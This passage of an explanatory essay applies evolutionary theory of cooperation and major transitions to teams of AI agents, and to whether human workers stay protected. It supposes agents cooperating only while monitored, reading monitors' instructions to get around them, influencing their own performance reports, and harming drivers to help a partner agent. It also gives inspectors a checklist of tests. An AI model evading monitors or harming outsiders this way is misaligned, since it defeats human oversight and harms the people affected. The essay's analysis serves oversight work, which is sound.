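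For Queller and Strassmann, a group can qualify as an organism without high relatedness, a single-cell start or a separate germ line, though these features help to explain how many groups became organisms. Its parts need not touch or even belong to the same species. By this standard, a team of different models on servers in different countries could come close to qualifying if its members cooperated nearly all the time and almost never worked against each other.

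Other definitions would exclude such a team. Bourke's definition requires common reproductive goals, which agents do not have. Even Queller and Strassmann describe parts that have evolved to cooperate, so applying their standard to agents means treating training as a substitute for evolution.

A group with little conflict can also seem more united than it is. Bourke distinguishes potential conflict, where members would do best from different outcomes, from actual conflict, where they act on the difference. When a queen has mated with several males, her workers would gain by raising full sisters rather than half-sisters as new queens, but they do not fight over it because they cannot tell the two apart. Agents might likewise appear united only because none has had the information or the opportunity to cheat.

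Members can also agree on one matter and disagree on another. A young termite whose mother has one mate loses nothing by raising siblings, so the family agrees about helping. But if the queen needs replacing, each worker does better by becoming queen herself, since her relatedness is 1/2 to her own offspring and only 1/4 to a sister's. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma argues that conflict played almost no part in the origin of such colonies because lifelong pairing had already aligned everyone's interests. Bourke replies that this argument covers the decision to help but leaves out the contest to become queen. A team of AI agents that shares one score could have a similar conflict over which agent leads if the developer gives the lead agent more computing power or is more likely to keep it.

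A group's unity may also change with its circumstances. *Contextual organismality*, a paper in evolutionary biology, therefore focuses on the conditions that strengthen or dissolve a group rather than giving it a fixed label. Testing a team of agents only once, during a calm week, would miss such changes.

### From cells to agents

Copies of one model are the nearest thing agents have to relatives. Frank points out that r in the pasture model need not come from genes, because anything that makes group members behave alike has the same effect. In the delivery company's game, an agent that does a favour loses 1 point and its partner gains 3, so helping is worthwhile on average when r × 3 is more than 1. Copies of one model that receive the same input would behave almost identically, which puts r far above the required 1/3.

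Whether the copies learn to help depends on how the company trains them. If it adjusts each copy to raise that copy's own score and treats the partner's behaviour as fixed, refusing still earns one point more, so both copies learn to refuse. If it instead pairs each version of the model with a copy of itself, a version that helps scores 2 and one that refuses scores 0, so the company keeps the one that helps. Copies can also come to differ after training, as they collect different notes and instructions.

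The company can instead use a shared reward, adding some fraction v of the partner's points to each agent's own reward. Helping then increases an agent's total reward when v × 3 is more than 1. Frank warns that r and v are easy to confuse because they take the same place in the equation. Relatedness (r) in the pasture model describes how alike the members behave. The fraction v describes how much weight an agent gives to another's success, so only v can make an agent help someone who does nothing in return.

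With a single team score, the agents also have a shared fate, meaning that each can succeed only if the team does. The company can undo this when it chooses which agents to copy. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, studies organisations of people and AI agents with the Price equation, which divides the change in a trait into selection between groups and selection within them:

change in the trait ∝ covariance between groups + average covariance within groups

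Covariance measures how much two quantities, here helping and score, rise and fall together. Suppose both agents in one delivery team help and score 2 each. In another team, one agent helps and scores −1, and the other refuses and scores 3. The covariance between the teams is +0.125, because the more helpful team does better. The covariance within the teams averages −0.5, because the agent that refuses outscores its partner. If the company makes more copies of agents with higher individual scores, both covariances count, and helping declines because their sum is −0.375. If it keeps or replaces whole teams according to their combined scores, only the covariance between teams counts, and helping spreads because it is positive.

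A team can stay together even after its members stop being alike. In another of Frank's models, each partner gets 1 point by working alone, nothing by cooperating with someone who does not, and, for example, 4 points if both cooperate. When no one cooperates yet, cooperation spreads only if relatedness, r, is above 1/4. Once everyone cooperates, anyone who goes back to working alone drops from 4 points to 1, so the partnership no longer needs any relatedness. Similarly, agents that began as copies could come to depend on each other's special skills and remain a team after retraining had made them quite different.

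The counterpart of policing is peer monitoring. For example, the route agent might check the shift agent's plans and block any that hoard vans. Checking takes time, so an agent scored individually does better by leaving it to others, as in the game that Kaiping and colleagues modelled. A developer can solve this by rewarding agents for monitoring. The table lists the other parallels and what weakens each one.

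| In biology | Among agents | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | Copies of one model, or rewards that count each other's results | Separate memories, instructions or further training |
| Policing | Agents that check each other and block selfish moves | Nobody rewards the time spent checking |
| Shared fate | One team score | The developer copies the best individuals |
| Fair meiosis | A rule for choosing which agents to keep that no agent can influence | Agents write their own performance reports |
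| Single-cell bottleneck | Restarting every agent from the same stored version | Agents carry notes from one run to the next |
| Separate germ line | A stored master version that working agents cannot alter | The developer trains the next version on the agents' output |
| Suppression of cancer | Shutting down a faulty agent before others copy it | Faults spread faster than anyone checks |

### Where the comparison fails

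Agents do not reproduce on their own. Paul Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) describes current AI systems as having "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update them, but the systems have no offspring. A delivery agent that cheats does not leave more copies of itself unless the company chooses to copy it. Hamilton's rule and Frank's formulas therefore cannot predict how selfish an agent will be. At most, they indicate whether a change in training is likely to make it more or less selfish.

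Reward stands in for offspring only during training. If the company stops training its agents, they no longer learn to compete harder from being monitored. The deep-sea fish is still a fair warning about agents that are trained under heavy monitoring and then deployed without it.

Developers, unlike evolution, can also plan ahead. An animal that keeps different strains of its helpful bacteria from mixing may benefit only much later, once the bacteria have evolved to be less selfish, so natural selection does not easily favour such control. A company can accept a cost this month to have a more cooperative team of agents next year. It can also replace all its agents overnight with copies of a single agent.

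In this respect, a developer is more like a farmer than a member of the group. Frank describes how some ants grow fungus for food, usually a single strain in each colony. When researchers gave ants fungus from other colonies, the ants chewed up and destroyed some of the foreign strains but always tended their own. The fungus is uniform partly because of the ants, and a team of agents may be united because of the developer in the same way. That unity could disappear if the developer changed the training.

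Developers may not always have this much control. Rainey suggests that businesses could store their routines, knowledge and training methods in AI systems that people then copy into new firms. Competition would favour whichever combinations of business and AI produced the most faithful copies. The agents would still not reproduce by themselves, but market competition would determine which kinds became common, and no single developer would control the result.

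Agents also differ from cells in what they can understand. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues observe that the parts of an integrated whole tend to become simpler over time, and that simple parts are easier to control. AI developers, by contrast, are making agents more capable. Unlike a worker bee, which cannot study how other bees detect her eggs, an agent may be able to read the monitor's instructions and find a way around them.

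### A checklist for a group of agents

An inspector can use these conditions as tests. A team that cooperates closely and shows almost no conflict throughout would be near the organism end of Queller and Strassmann's scale. If the team does this only when monitored, its cooperation is less secure than it looks.

1. Are the agents copies of one model, and do they stay alike? Let two of them work separately for a week, then give both the same decisions and count how often they agree.
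2. How much does each agent's reward depend on the others' results? Compare that weight with the cost of a typical favour divided by its benefit, which is 1/3 in the delivery game.
3. Can an agent do well while its team does badly? Look at which agents the developer copies, promotes or gives more computing power, as well as at the training score.
4. How much of the gain from cheating does monitoring remove, and who pays for it? If the agents that monitor lose reward by doing so, expect them to do less of it as training continues.
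5. What happens when monitoring stops? Switch it off in a simulation without telling the agents. A surge in selfish behaviour means that monitoring was holding the team together.
6. Do the agents use a safe opportunity to gain at each other's expense? Offer them several kinds, including a chance to become the lead agent.
7. Can working agents influence the next version? Trace whether their notes, reports or output reach the training data.
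8. What does the team do about a defector? Add one on purpose, and record how long the others take to notice it, whether they stop it and whether any of them copy it.
9. Does cooperation survive a change of members or task? The pricing agents mostly lost their high prices when researchers paired them with strangers.
10. Can each agent still work alone? If not, the team may hold together even after the developer removes the shared score that first united it.

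## Working out whether humans are inside the group

A team of agents could do well on all ten of these tests and still send a tired driver out for a twelfth hour. In nature, some close-knit groups attack their neighbours, but very different organisms also form lasting partnerships.

### Adding the outsider to Hamilton's rule

Hamilton's rule weighs a helper's loss against a recipient's gain. Some favours also harm a third party, and one more term can cover them:

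r × b − rₒ × h > c

Here h is the harm to the outsider, and rₒ is the helper's tie to the outsider. Selection favours the act when the left side is larger than c. The formula only illustrates how the quantities trade off, and it cannot predict what a real agent will do. With agents, r and rₒ are easiest to think of as the weights an agent gives to its partner's points and to the driver's, like the fraction v in a shared reward.

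Suppose granting the twelfth hour takes 1 point from the shift agent, gives the route agent 3 and takes 10 from an exhausted driver. The table shows what granting the hour is worth to the shift agent, 3r − 10rₒ − 1. The agent grants it when this value is above zero.

| Tie to the route agent (r) | No tie to the driver (rₒ = 0) | rₒ = 0.1 | rₒ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 | −3.4 |
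| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

When the shift agent has no tie to the driver and only a weak tie to its partner (r = 0.2), it refuses to grant the hour only because the favour is not worth a point. If r rises to 0.5, it grants the hour, even though it still has no tie to the driver. Adding a tie of 0.1 to the driver makes it refuse again. That tie is too weak to make it refuse when the agents count each other's points in full, as they do with a single team score.

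The driver is safe when rₒ is at least

(r × b − c) / h

which is 0.05 when r is 0.5 and 0.2 when r is 1. A developer who binds agents more closely therefore has to strengthen their tie to outsiders as well, or outsiders will be less safe than before.

Preventing small harms takes a stronger tie than preventing large ones. If a favour took 3 points from the driver instead of 10, the tie would have to be about 0.17 for the agent to refuse when r is 0.5, so an agent with a tie of 0.1 would grant it. Ten such favours would take 30 points from drivers in total. A weak tie can therefore stop an agent from seriously harming one driver but still let it shorten every driver's lunch break by ten minutes.

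A tie can also be negative, as relatedness is in biology when two individuals are less alike than they would be by chance. If r is 0.2 and rₒ is −0.1, granting the hour is worth 0.6, because the driver's loss now counts in favour of the act, a case biologists call spite.

Psychologists use almost the same sum to describe people. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, write a person's preferences as

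u = x + αxᵢ + γxₒ

where x is the person's own payoff, xᵢ is the payoff of someone in their group and xₒ is the payoff of someone outside it. With payoffs of −1, 3 and −10, this gives the same answer as the table, with α in place of r and γ in place of rₒ. A person favours the in-group when γ is smaller than α, and treats both groups alike when the two are equal. An agent with an α of 0.5 and a γ of 0.1 clearly favours its own group, but it still refuses the twelfth hour. People therefore don't need equal standing with agents to be safe from serious harm.

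Selfishness can distort a measurement of γ, because a completely selfish person gives nothing to anyone and so can look even-handed. Böhm and colleagues avoid this by asking people to divide money between an in-group member and an out-group member, with nothing at stake for themselves. An inspector could likewise ask the shift agent to divide points between the route agent and a driver when its own score does not depend on the answer.

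### Peace inside, fighting at the border

*The underdog invader*, a paper on invasive ants, defines a supercolony as an area where workers from different nests do not attack one another. Supercolonies develop when ants lose their aggression towards other nests. Without rivals of their own species, they can grow extremely large and take over local resources. The big-headed ant has a supercolony in north-eastern Australia that stretches for up to 3,000 km.

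This tolerance has limits among Argentine ants. *Behavioural and chemical evidence for multiple colonisation of the Argentine ant* reports that ants from different nests in South Africa's Western Cape were rarely aggressive to each other, but every pairing that involved ants from one nest near Elim led to aggression. Those ants had a different mix of the waxy chemicals that coat an ant's body, and the researchers concluded that they belonged to another supercolony.

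Argentine ant supercolonies remain hostile even when they live side by side. *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles* reports that ants at the border between supercolonies fight more fiercely than ants from distant places that have never met, because earlier fights make them more aggressive. Food affects the chemicals on an ant's body, so the researchers also gave neighbouring supercolonies the same diet, but this did not significantly reduce aggression between them in the field.

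These ants illustrate a risk in Softmax's plan to align agents in larger and larger groups. The group an ant tolerates can grow to include strangers hundreds of kilometres away and still exclude a neighbour with the wrong scent. Agents might similarly learn to cooperate with millions of unfamiliar agents, but only those that send familiar signals. A developer who saw cooperation spread that far could wrongly conclude that it would also extend to humans.

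### Could hostility help cooperation evolve?

Peace and hostility merely exist together in the ants, but Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles proposed in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007) that among early humans, each could have helped the other to evolve. They call the combination of sacrifice for one's own group and hostility towards others "parochial altruism".

The simulation has 20 groups of 26 adults. Each adult is either altruistic or not, and either parochial or tolerant. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the group shares equally, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. Only tolerant people gain when two groups meet peacefully. Both altruism and parochialism therefore put a person at a disadvantage within the group.

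War can make up for this disadvantage. In each generation, every group meets another. If 90% of each group is tolerant, the meeting has a 19% chance of turning hostile, and more intolerance raises that chance. Only parochial altruists fight, because the others will not risk their lives for the group. The chance that a hostile meeting becomes a war equals the difference between the groups' shares of fighters. If those shares are 80% and 60%, the chance is 20%. In a war, 14% of the fighters on each side die. If the stronger side wins, half of the losing group's survivors also die, and the winners' offspring take their places.

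Over thousands of generations, the simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the warlike state, about two thirds of people were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings were hostile. In the peaceful state, parochial altruists made up 4% of the population and 24% of meetings were hostile. The population could switch from the peaceful state to the warlike one in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Smaller groups and less migration made parochial altruists more common, because both increased the differences between groups.

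Neither state had many people who were both altruistic and tolerant, which is the combination we would want in an AI agent. In this model, altruism spreads only because altruists help win wars, so peace removes its advantage. A developer can avoid that problem by rewarding agents directly for helping people outside the team. But a developer who ranks teams against each other and copies the winners would recreate some of the conditions that made parochial altruism succeed, especially if teams can win by sabotaging their rivals.

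There are good reasons not to treat the model as history. Choi and Bowles acknowledged that they had no evidence for the kind of genes they modelled, and that upbringing and teaching can override human parochialism. Böhm and colleagues report that most scholars now find the genetic version implausible, partly because of the extra assumptions it needs. A cultural version, in which preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations, remains possible.

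The evidence that altruism and hostility occur together is also mixed, according to *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism*. Chimpanzees, at least, seem to cooperate more closely when there is an outside threat. In *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues (2022) describe group cohesion as an integral part of how chimpanzees compete with neighbouring groups.

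Böhm and colleagues tested the cultural version with people from groups in real conflicts. In one experiment, 193 fans of two rival German football clubs could keep some money or put it into a fund that helped their own side and harmed the other. Fans contributed more if they cared more about their own side or less about the rivals. So concern for their own group led people to harm outsiders when there was no other way to help it.

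Another experiment gave 425 American Democrats and Republicans the extra option of helping their own side without hurting the other. People who cared about their own side still put slightly more into the harmful fund, but caring was much more strongly linked to contributions to the harmless one. How a caring group member treats outsiders therefore depends partly on the available options. If the shift agent can borrow a rested driver from another depot, it can help the route agent without exhausting anyone.

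In four of the five samples, people who were generous to their own group also tended to be more even-handed between groups. This gives some support to the prediction that cooperation is a general disposition. The exception was the Nyangatom, a people in Ethiopia who often fight with neighbouring groups. Among 111 Nyangatom, generosity and even-handedness were unrelated, and all but 11 moderately favoured their own people over a hostile group. Those who lived near the border were more generous to other Nyangatom than those further inland, but no more biased against the hostile group.

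In the last experiment, Americans favoured their own side more when they saw a sharper conflict with the other group, while their generosity stayed the same. Choi and Bowles's model cannot represent this variation, because each person in it is equally parochial towards every out-group. Similarly, an agent that treats rival agents fairly might treat drivers or customers differently, so an inspector should test its behaviour towards each group separately.

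### When partners are different from the start

Humans would have to join a team of AI agents as unlike partners, since they cannot be copies of the agents. Some of the most successful partnerships in biology began that way. David Queller's *Liberté, egalité, fraternité* distinguishes two types of major evolutionary transition. Fraternal transitions unite similar units, such as the cells of an animal, while egalitarian transitions unite different ones, as when two kinds of microbe merged into the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend.

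| | Fraternal | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | Alike and interchangeable | Different and not interchangeable |
| Examples | Cells in an animal, insects in a colony | Nucleus and mitochondria in a cell, genes in a chromosome |
| First advantage | Economies of scale | Division of labour |
| Do some partners reproduce for the others? | Yes | No |
| What controls conflict | Kinship | Mutual dependence |

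A team made up of copies of one model resembles a fraternal group. Adding the human driver would be an egalitarian step, because the driver contributes something different and doesn't share the agents' origin. Softmax's last stage, in which groups of agents align with humans, would therefore need different bonds from the earlier stages. Success in those stages would be little evidence of whether the new bonds will form.

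The partners in an "egalitarian" group can end up unequal, as they did in the complex cell, which came from two microbes. An archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the genes, and a bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. The mitochondrion has lost most of its own genes and works under the control of the nucleus. Still, the partnership has lasted, and it shows what can keep a different kind of partner inside a group.

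#### Mutual dependence

Each partner in an egalitarian transition provides something the other lacks. A cell without mitochondria runs short of energy, and mitochondria cannot live outside the cell, so neither can gain for long by destroying the other. This mutual dependence protects the partners most when both would lose a lot by separating and neither can find a substitute.

This does not protect each mitochondrion, just as it does not protect each driver in a large delivery network. Most cells have many mitochondria and break down those that stop working properly.

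#### Joint inheritance

Partners of different kinds share a fate when they are inherited together. *Evolutionary Connectionism*, a paper on how biological organisation evolves, describes egalitarian transitions as linking lineages that were once inherited separately. Mitochondria, for example, travel inside the egg, so they reach the next generation only if the whole organism reproduces.

Even then, conflict could return if both parents passed on their mitochondria, because different strains would meet in one cell and could compete at the cell's expense. Bourke notes that inheriting mitochondria from only one parent keeps this conflict under control.

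*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment showing how selecting partners together can protect the weaker one. Researchers mixed equal numbers of red and green bacteria in 60 small wells. The two kinds differed only in a fluorescent marker, but the green ones grew slightly faster. Every 48 hours, the researchers discarded half of the communities and used each survivor to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, green bacteria took over every well within 35 rounds. The red bacteria survived when the researchers instead kept the communities with the most even mix of colours.

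In the delivery company, the drivers are like the red bacteria, because agents improve and multiply faster than people. The company could judge each depot's agents and drivers together, and copy agents only from depots where both do well. The choice of measure would be crucial. The red bacteria survived because the researchers selected for an even mix. If they had selected for the total number of bacteria, the faster-growing green ones would probably have displaced the red. A company that judges depots only by parcels delivered does nothing to keep its drivers in the partnership.

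#### The power to withhold

Some partners cooperate even though they are not passed down together from parent to offspring. Soybeans and other legumes house bacteria in small lumps on their roots called nodules. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Each new plant picks up its bacteria from the soil, so a strain could benefit by taking the food without supplying nitrogen.

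The plant can punish such bacteria. In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues replaced the air around soybean nodules with a mixture of argon and oxygen, which left the bacteria with almost no nitrogen to convert. Those bacteria reproduced only about half as much as bacteria in normal air, apparently because the plant had reduced their oxygen supply. Biologists call this punishment a sanction. It works between unrelated partners, unlike the policing that worker bees do inside their colony.

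The sanction works because the plant can respond to each nodule separately, controls something the bacteria need, and has other nodules to rely on. A company that runs its own computers is in a similar position if it can identify which agent did harm, cut off that agent's computing power, and continue with other agents. A single driver has none of these advantages. Drivers could gain some of them by acting together, for example through a union that can see the agents' records and call a strike.

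### Humans and AI as one individual

Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg argued in the journal PNAS in 2025 that humans and AI might become a single evolutionary individual, meaning that natural selection would act on the two as a unit. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, quotes the opening of their article, which describes a hypothetical AI system that spreads throughout society, advises people and mediates between them, and learns from them while also shaping them. The system would not need to copy itself, although it would probably modify its own code.

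The model for this idea is the complex cell. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a press release about the article from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes humans as providing reproduction and energy while AI serves as the information hub. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this arrangement in AI's influence on whom people meet, which jobs they get and what education they can reach. People also rely on AI for memory and decisions, which may make it increasingly hard for them to manage without it.

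Dependence alone would not create such an individual. Rainey argued in 2023 that children would also have to inherit the partnership. He imagined a law requiring everyone to carry an AI device and copy its contents to their children's devices. Families would then differ in their combination of genes and AI, and the more successful combinations would become more common. He noted that AI depends fully on humans from the start. Humans do not yet depend fully on AI, but he expected selection on the pair to change that quickly.

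In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey added that AI differs from the bacterium that became the mitochondrion because people made it. He calls a transition "autogenic" when a lineage produces a new component from within itself and then passes it on to its offspring. He describes three ways in which AI might become part of human evolution:

- **A lasting system that does not reproduce.** It changes which people thrive, but humans and AI do not reproduce as a unit. Today's language models are closest to this.
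- **AI lineages that reproduce and evolve.** They could form partnerships with people, as bacteria do with plants. Their interests might also drift away from people's, so the partnership would need policing, sanctions or a choice of partners.
- **AI that parents pass on to children.** Each child receives a system shaped by the parents' use of it. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

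A new component that arises within a group can still harm it. Rainey's example is transmissible cancer, which begins in one animal's own cells and then spreads to other animals as a separate lineage. Such cancers infect dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish. However, cells that break away do not always remain harmful. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited their group sometimes became the cells through which the group reproduced.

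Several objections make the full transition look remote. Rainey himself calls the analysis speculative. Schönfeldt writes in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* that it is still unclear how humans and reproducing AI lineages would come under this kind of selection. Ordinary commercial decisions would also shape the agents long before selection on families had much effect, because a human generation takes about 25 years, and a developer that releases two models a year would produce 50 in that time.

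Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that people can depend heavily on a tool without forming a single mind with it. A driver may be unable to find an address without a navigation system, but the system remains an outside aid. Shi distinguishes five levels of integration between humans and AI, from using a tool for one task to jointly maintaining and revising memories that guide both partners. In Shi's view, help with organising information is already common, closer routines are emerging, and nobody has established the highest level.

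### Would inclusion be good for people?

Becoming part of a larger individual might protect humans from destruction without leaving them free. Rainey points out that every known transition of this kind has reduced the autonomy of the parts. He warns that humans could end up like the mitochondrion, essential but subordinate. Selection would favour whichever partner could best coordinate the whole, even if that was the AI that humans had created.

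Hochberg is more relaxed. In the Max Planck release, he describes such a change as neither abnormal "nor necessarily threatening", because past losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. But stability benefits the whole, and people who are only parts of it may want something else. Mitochondria are very successful by evolutionary standards, since almost every animal and plant cell contains them. A future in which people were numerous and well fed but made no important decisions could count as the same kind of success, though most people would not choose it.

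Hochberg and Rainey want people to steer the process towards cooperation while preserving human agency, according to a summary from the Santa Fe Institute. They also think it is hard to predict whether such a transition would be beneficial.

The effects of including humans would depend largely on who sets the terms. Rainey worries that governments, or political and religious groups, could serve their own goals by altering the information that passes from parents to children. *Instrumental succession*, a paper on the transfer of control to AI, argues that a merger is already under way and that a few powerful people and organisations are deciding how it happens. Inclusion might give them control and leave everyone else dependent. As a safeguard, Shi proposes letting people accept, reject, reinterpret or delete whatever a shared system remembers on their behalf. In the delivery company, drivers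 would need a comparable right to correct their records and refuse a shift.

### If agents stop depending on people

Two of the protections described above can be added to the inequality for harmed outsiders. Suppose every point the driver loses later costs the shift agent d points, because tired drivers deliver fewer parcels. Suppose also that people notice a harmful favour with probability p and respond by withholding something worth D points to the agent. The shift agent then grants the hour only when

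r × b − (rₒ + d) × h > c + p × D

For an agent with an r of 0.5 and no tie to the driver, the twelfth hour is worth 0.5 without either protection, so the agent grants it. If d is 0.1, the hour is worth −0.5 and the agent refuses. If the company can call in a replacement driver at any moment, d falls to 0 and the agent grants the hour again.

Sanctions can deter harmful favours for a while. If people notice one harmful favour in ten and can withhold computing power worth 20 points, the expected penalty is 2 points and the agent refuses. If the agent can get most of that computing power elsewhere, it loses only 4 points when people withhold it, and the expected penalty falls to 0.4. Granting the hour then leaves the agent 0.1 points ahead, so it grants it again.

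People can lose the power to withhold cooperation from agents even if the agents still need them. A company that cannot deliver parcels without its agents may hesitate to switch them off, however badly they treat the drivers. An inspector should therefore ask how long the company could run without the agents and how long the agents could run without the company. If the first period is getting shorter and the second longer, people are losing this power.

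Once dependence and sanctions are gone, only rₒ still protects the driver. But rₒ is hard to measure while the other protections are in place, because an agent with an rₒ of 0 and a d of 0.1 makes the same choices as one with an rₒ of 0.1 and a d of 0. The company could separate them in a simulation where the driver retires at the end of the shift, there is a full supply of replacements, and the agents see no sign that anyone is monitoring them. An agent that refuses the twelfth hour in normal conditions but grants it in the simulation was protecting the driver only because it needed the driver or feared a penalty.

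## Choosing the games and rewards used in training

A developer can influence whether the shift agent forms any tie to the driver by choosing which games the agents play in training, who else plays, and whose results count towards the reward. The four common ways of getting agents to cooperate each teach them something different.

### What each kind of reward teaches

With a shared team reward, agents gain nothing by cheating one another. But an agent that does nothing gets full credit for its partner's work, which makes it hard for training to separate useful actions from useless ones. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem. The agents also never train with a partner whose reward differs from their own. According to Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, methods that align everyone's incentives in this way tend to be brittle and to work poorly in new situations.

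A developer can instead use the weighted reward described earlier, which adds a fraction of the partner's score to an agent's own. If the fraction is 1, both agents maximise the same sum, so the scheme becomes a shared team reward.

Repeated play can produce cooperation without changing anyone's reward. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser, 2026) trained agents against a wide variety of other players. The agents learned to adapt to each partner during a game, so a partner could pressure them by cooperating only if they did. When both sides could apply this pressure, they learned to cooperate. Agents trained this way learn to treat others well if those others can punish bad treatment.

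A selfish agent can look fair. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained a language model on examples of purely selfish choices and then had it play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. The selfish model frequently proposed equal splits, which was consistent with its stated beliefs about the other player. Offering half makes sense for a selfish player if the other might reject anything less.

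Finally, a developer can let agents punish defectors. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) used two games in which an agent could give up 1 point to fire a beam that took 50 points from its target. Selfish agents fired so often early in training that their total scores were negative. They soon learned to stop punishing one another but never learned to cooperate. Punishment supports cooperation only if agents aim it at defectors, and even then it discourages only the acts that the punishers object to.

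### A Stag Hunt

The Stag Hunt is a game in which two players would both do best by cooperating but may be too cautious to try. Each chooses to hunt either a stag, which takes two hunters, or a hare, which takes one. The table lists the first agent's payoff first.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

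In the delivery game, refusing to help always earned an agent one point more. In the stag hunt, an agent does better by hunting stag if its partner does the same. If it thinks its partner will hunt stag with probability p, it can expect an average of 4p points from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare. A selfish agent therefore hunts stag only if p is above 0.75. Two agents that each put the probability at 0.7 will both hunt hare, which confirms their doubts, so they will keep hunting hare.

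Now suppose the agent's reward also includes its partner's payoff, multiplied by a weight A. The two choices are worth:

stag: p(4 + 4A) + (1 − p)(3A)

hare: 3p + (1 − p)(3 + 3A)

The terms with 3A cancel, because a partner that hunts hare gets 3 whatever the agent does. Hunting stag is better when

p > 3/(4 + 4A)

The threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.5 when A is 0.5, and to 0.375 when A is 1. Agents that each put the probability at 0.7 would now hunt the stag.

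But the weight covers only those whom the designer includes in the reward. Suppose each agent that hunts stag also tramples crops worth 6 points to a farmer. If both agents hunt stag instead of hare, they gain 2 points in total and the farmer loses 12. The threshold is still 0.375, because the reward doesn't include the farmer's loss. Raising A makes the agents more willing to trample the crops, because they care more about each other's success.

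If the designer adds the farmer's loss with weight B, the threshold becomes (3 + 6B)/(4 + 4A). When A and B are both 1, the threshold is 9/8, which no probability can reach, so the agents leave the stag alone.

### Can one prosocial agent change a group?

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied what happens when a developer controls only one of the players. They gave an agent the reward

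(1 − α) × its own payoff + α × its partner's payoff

An α of 0.5 gives both payoffs equal weight, like an A of 1 above. They proved that increasing α for either agent widens the range of starting beliefs from which both learn to hunt stag. Above a certain level of α, the agents always learn to do so, except from the most extreme starting beliefs. With the payoffs in the table, that level is 1, at which an agent ignores its own payoff completely.

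In the researchers' simplest experiment, both agents learned by trial and error. The reward was 2 for hunting together and 1 for foraging, and the researchers varied the loss from hunting alone. Making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial.

A single agent had less influence in larger groups. When five agents formed a star, with one in the centre linked to the other four, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that all five would hunt. Making one agent prosocial made little difference when every agent was linked to every other. In another game, a joint project whose success depended on whoever put in the least effort, even five prosocial agents rarely all put in full effort.

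The results also depended on what the agents happened to discover early in training. In one grid game, a young plant gave 1 point to whoever picked it, while a mature plant gave 2 points to both players. Having one prosocial agent helped, because once that agent waited, its partner could easily learn to wait too. In another game, a stag chased the nearest agent and injured any agent that met it alone. Having one prosocial agent made little difference, because it usually met the stag without its partner and learned to keep away from it.

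Peysakhovich and Lerer warned that a selfish partner could exploit a prosocial agent in other games, and that being prosocial does not benefit the agent if its partner cannot adapt. The agents were small networks that learned from scratch and played only with the partners they had trained with. The experiments show how concern for a partner can help a group reach a good outcome, but they did not test how the agents would treat a new partner, human or artificial.

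### Populations with mixed preferences

McKee and colleagues asked whether agents would learn more flexible behaviour if they cared about others to different degrees. They gave each agent a Social Value Orientation, a concept from psychology that describes how someone prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. They expressed the division as an angle:

angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

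At 0°, an agent wants all the reward for itself. At 45° it wants the others to receive as much as it does on average, and at 90° it wants everything to go to them. During training, each agent lost reward in proportion to the gap between the angle it wanted and the angle it observed:

U = own reward − w × |desired angle − observed angle|

The weight w sets how much the gap matters. The angle depends only on the ratio of rewards, so giving everyone 1 point produces the same 45° as giving everyone 100. The average includes only members of the group. If the route agent and the shift agent score 10 each, they reach 45° whether the driver goes home on time or works all night.

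Each population had 30 agents, which played in random groups of five. In one game, apples grew back only if the agents left some on each patch. In the other, apples grew only if some agents left the orchard to clean a polluted river. Agents with higher angles left more apples and cleaned more of the river.

Uniform populations of complete altruists collected many apples in total, but the rewards were very unequal. Most agents did the selfless work, while a few specialised in collecting the apples. McKee and colleagues therefore compared median rewards to see how a typical agent fared. In the first game, the median was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In the second, it was 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones. They concluded that agents in mixed populations had learned more general policies, since a typical agent could both collect apples and protect the supply.

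The evidence for generality is indirect, because no agent had to play with anyone from outside its population. Variety may also not explain the whole difference between mixed and uniform populations. Mixed populations did best when their average angle was 75°, but the uniform populations had angles of 0°, 45° or 90°, so some of the benefit could have come from being highly but not completely altruistic.

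### How Melting Pot scores agents with strangers

Melting Pot is a set of games for testing how trained agents behave with unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with 21 games and more than 80 test scenarios. Agents first train together in a game. Researchers then test some of them in the same game with bots they have never met, without letting the agents learn any further.

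When the agents outnumber the bots, they are residents and have to keep cooperating despite a few strangers. When the bots outnumber them, they are visitors and have to work out the local conventions. A separate test fills every place in the game with copies of one agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved as it does.

The main score is the average reward of the agents under test:

score = total reward of the tested agents / number of tested agents

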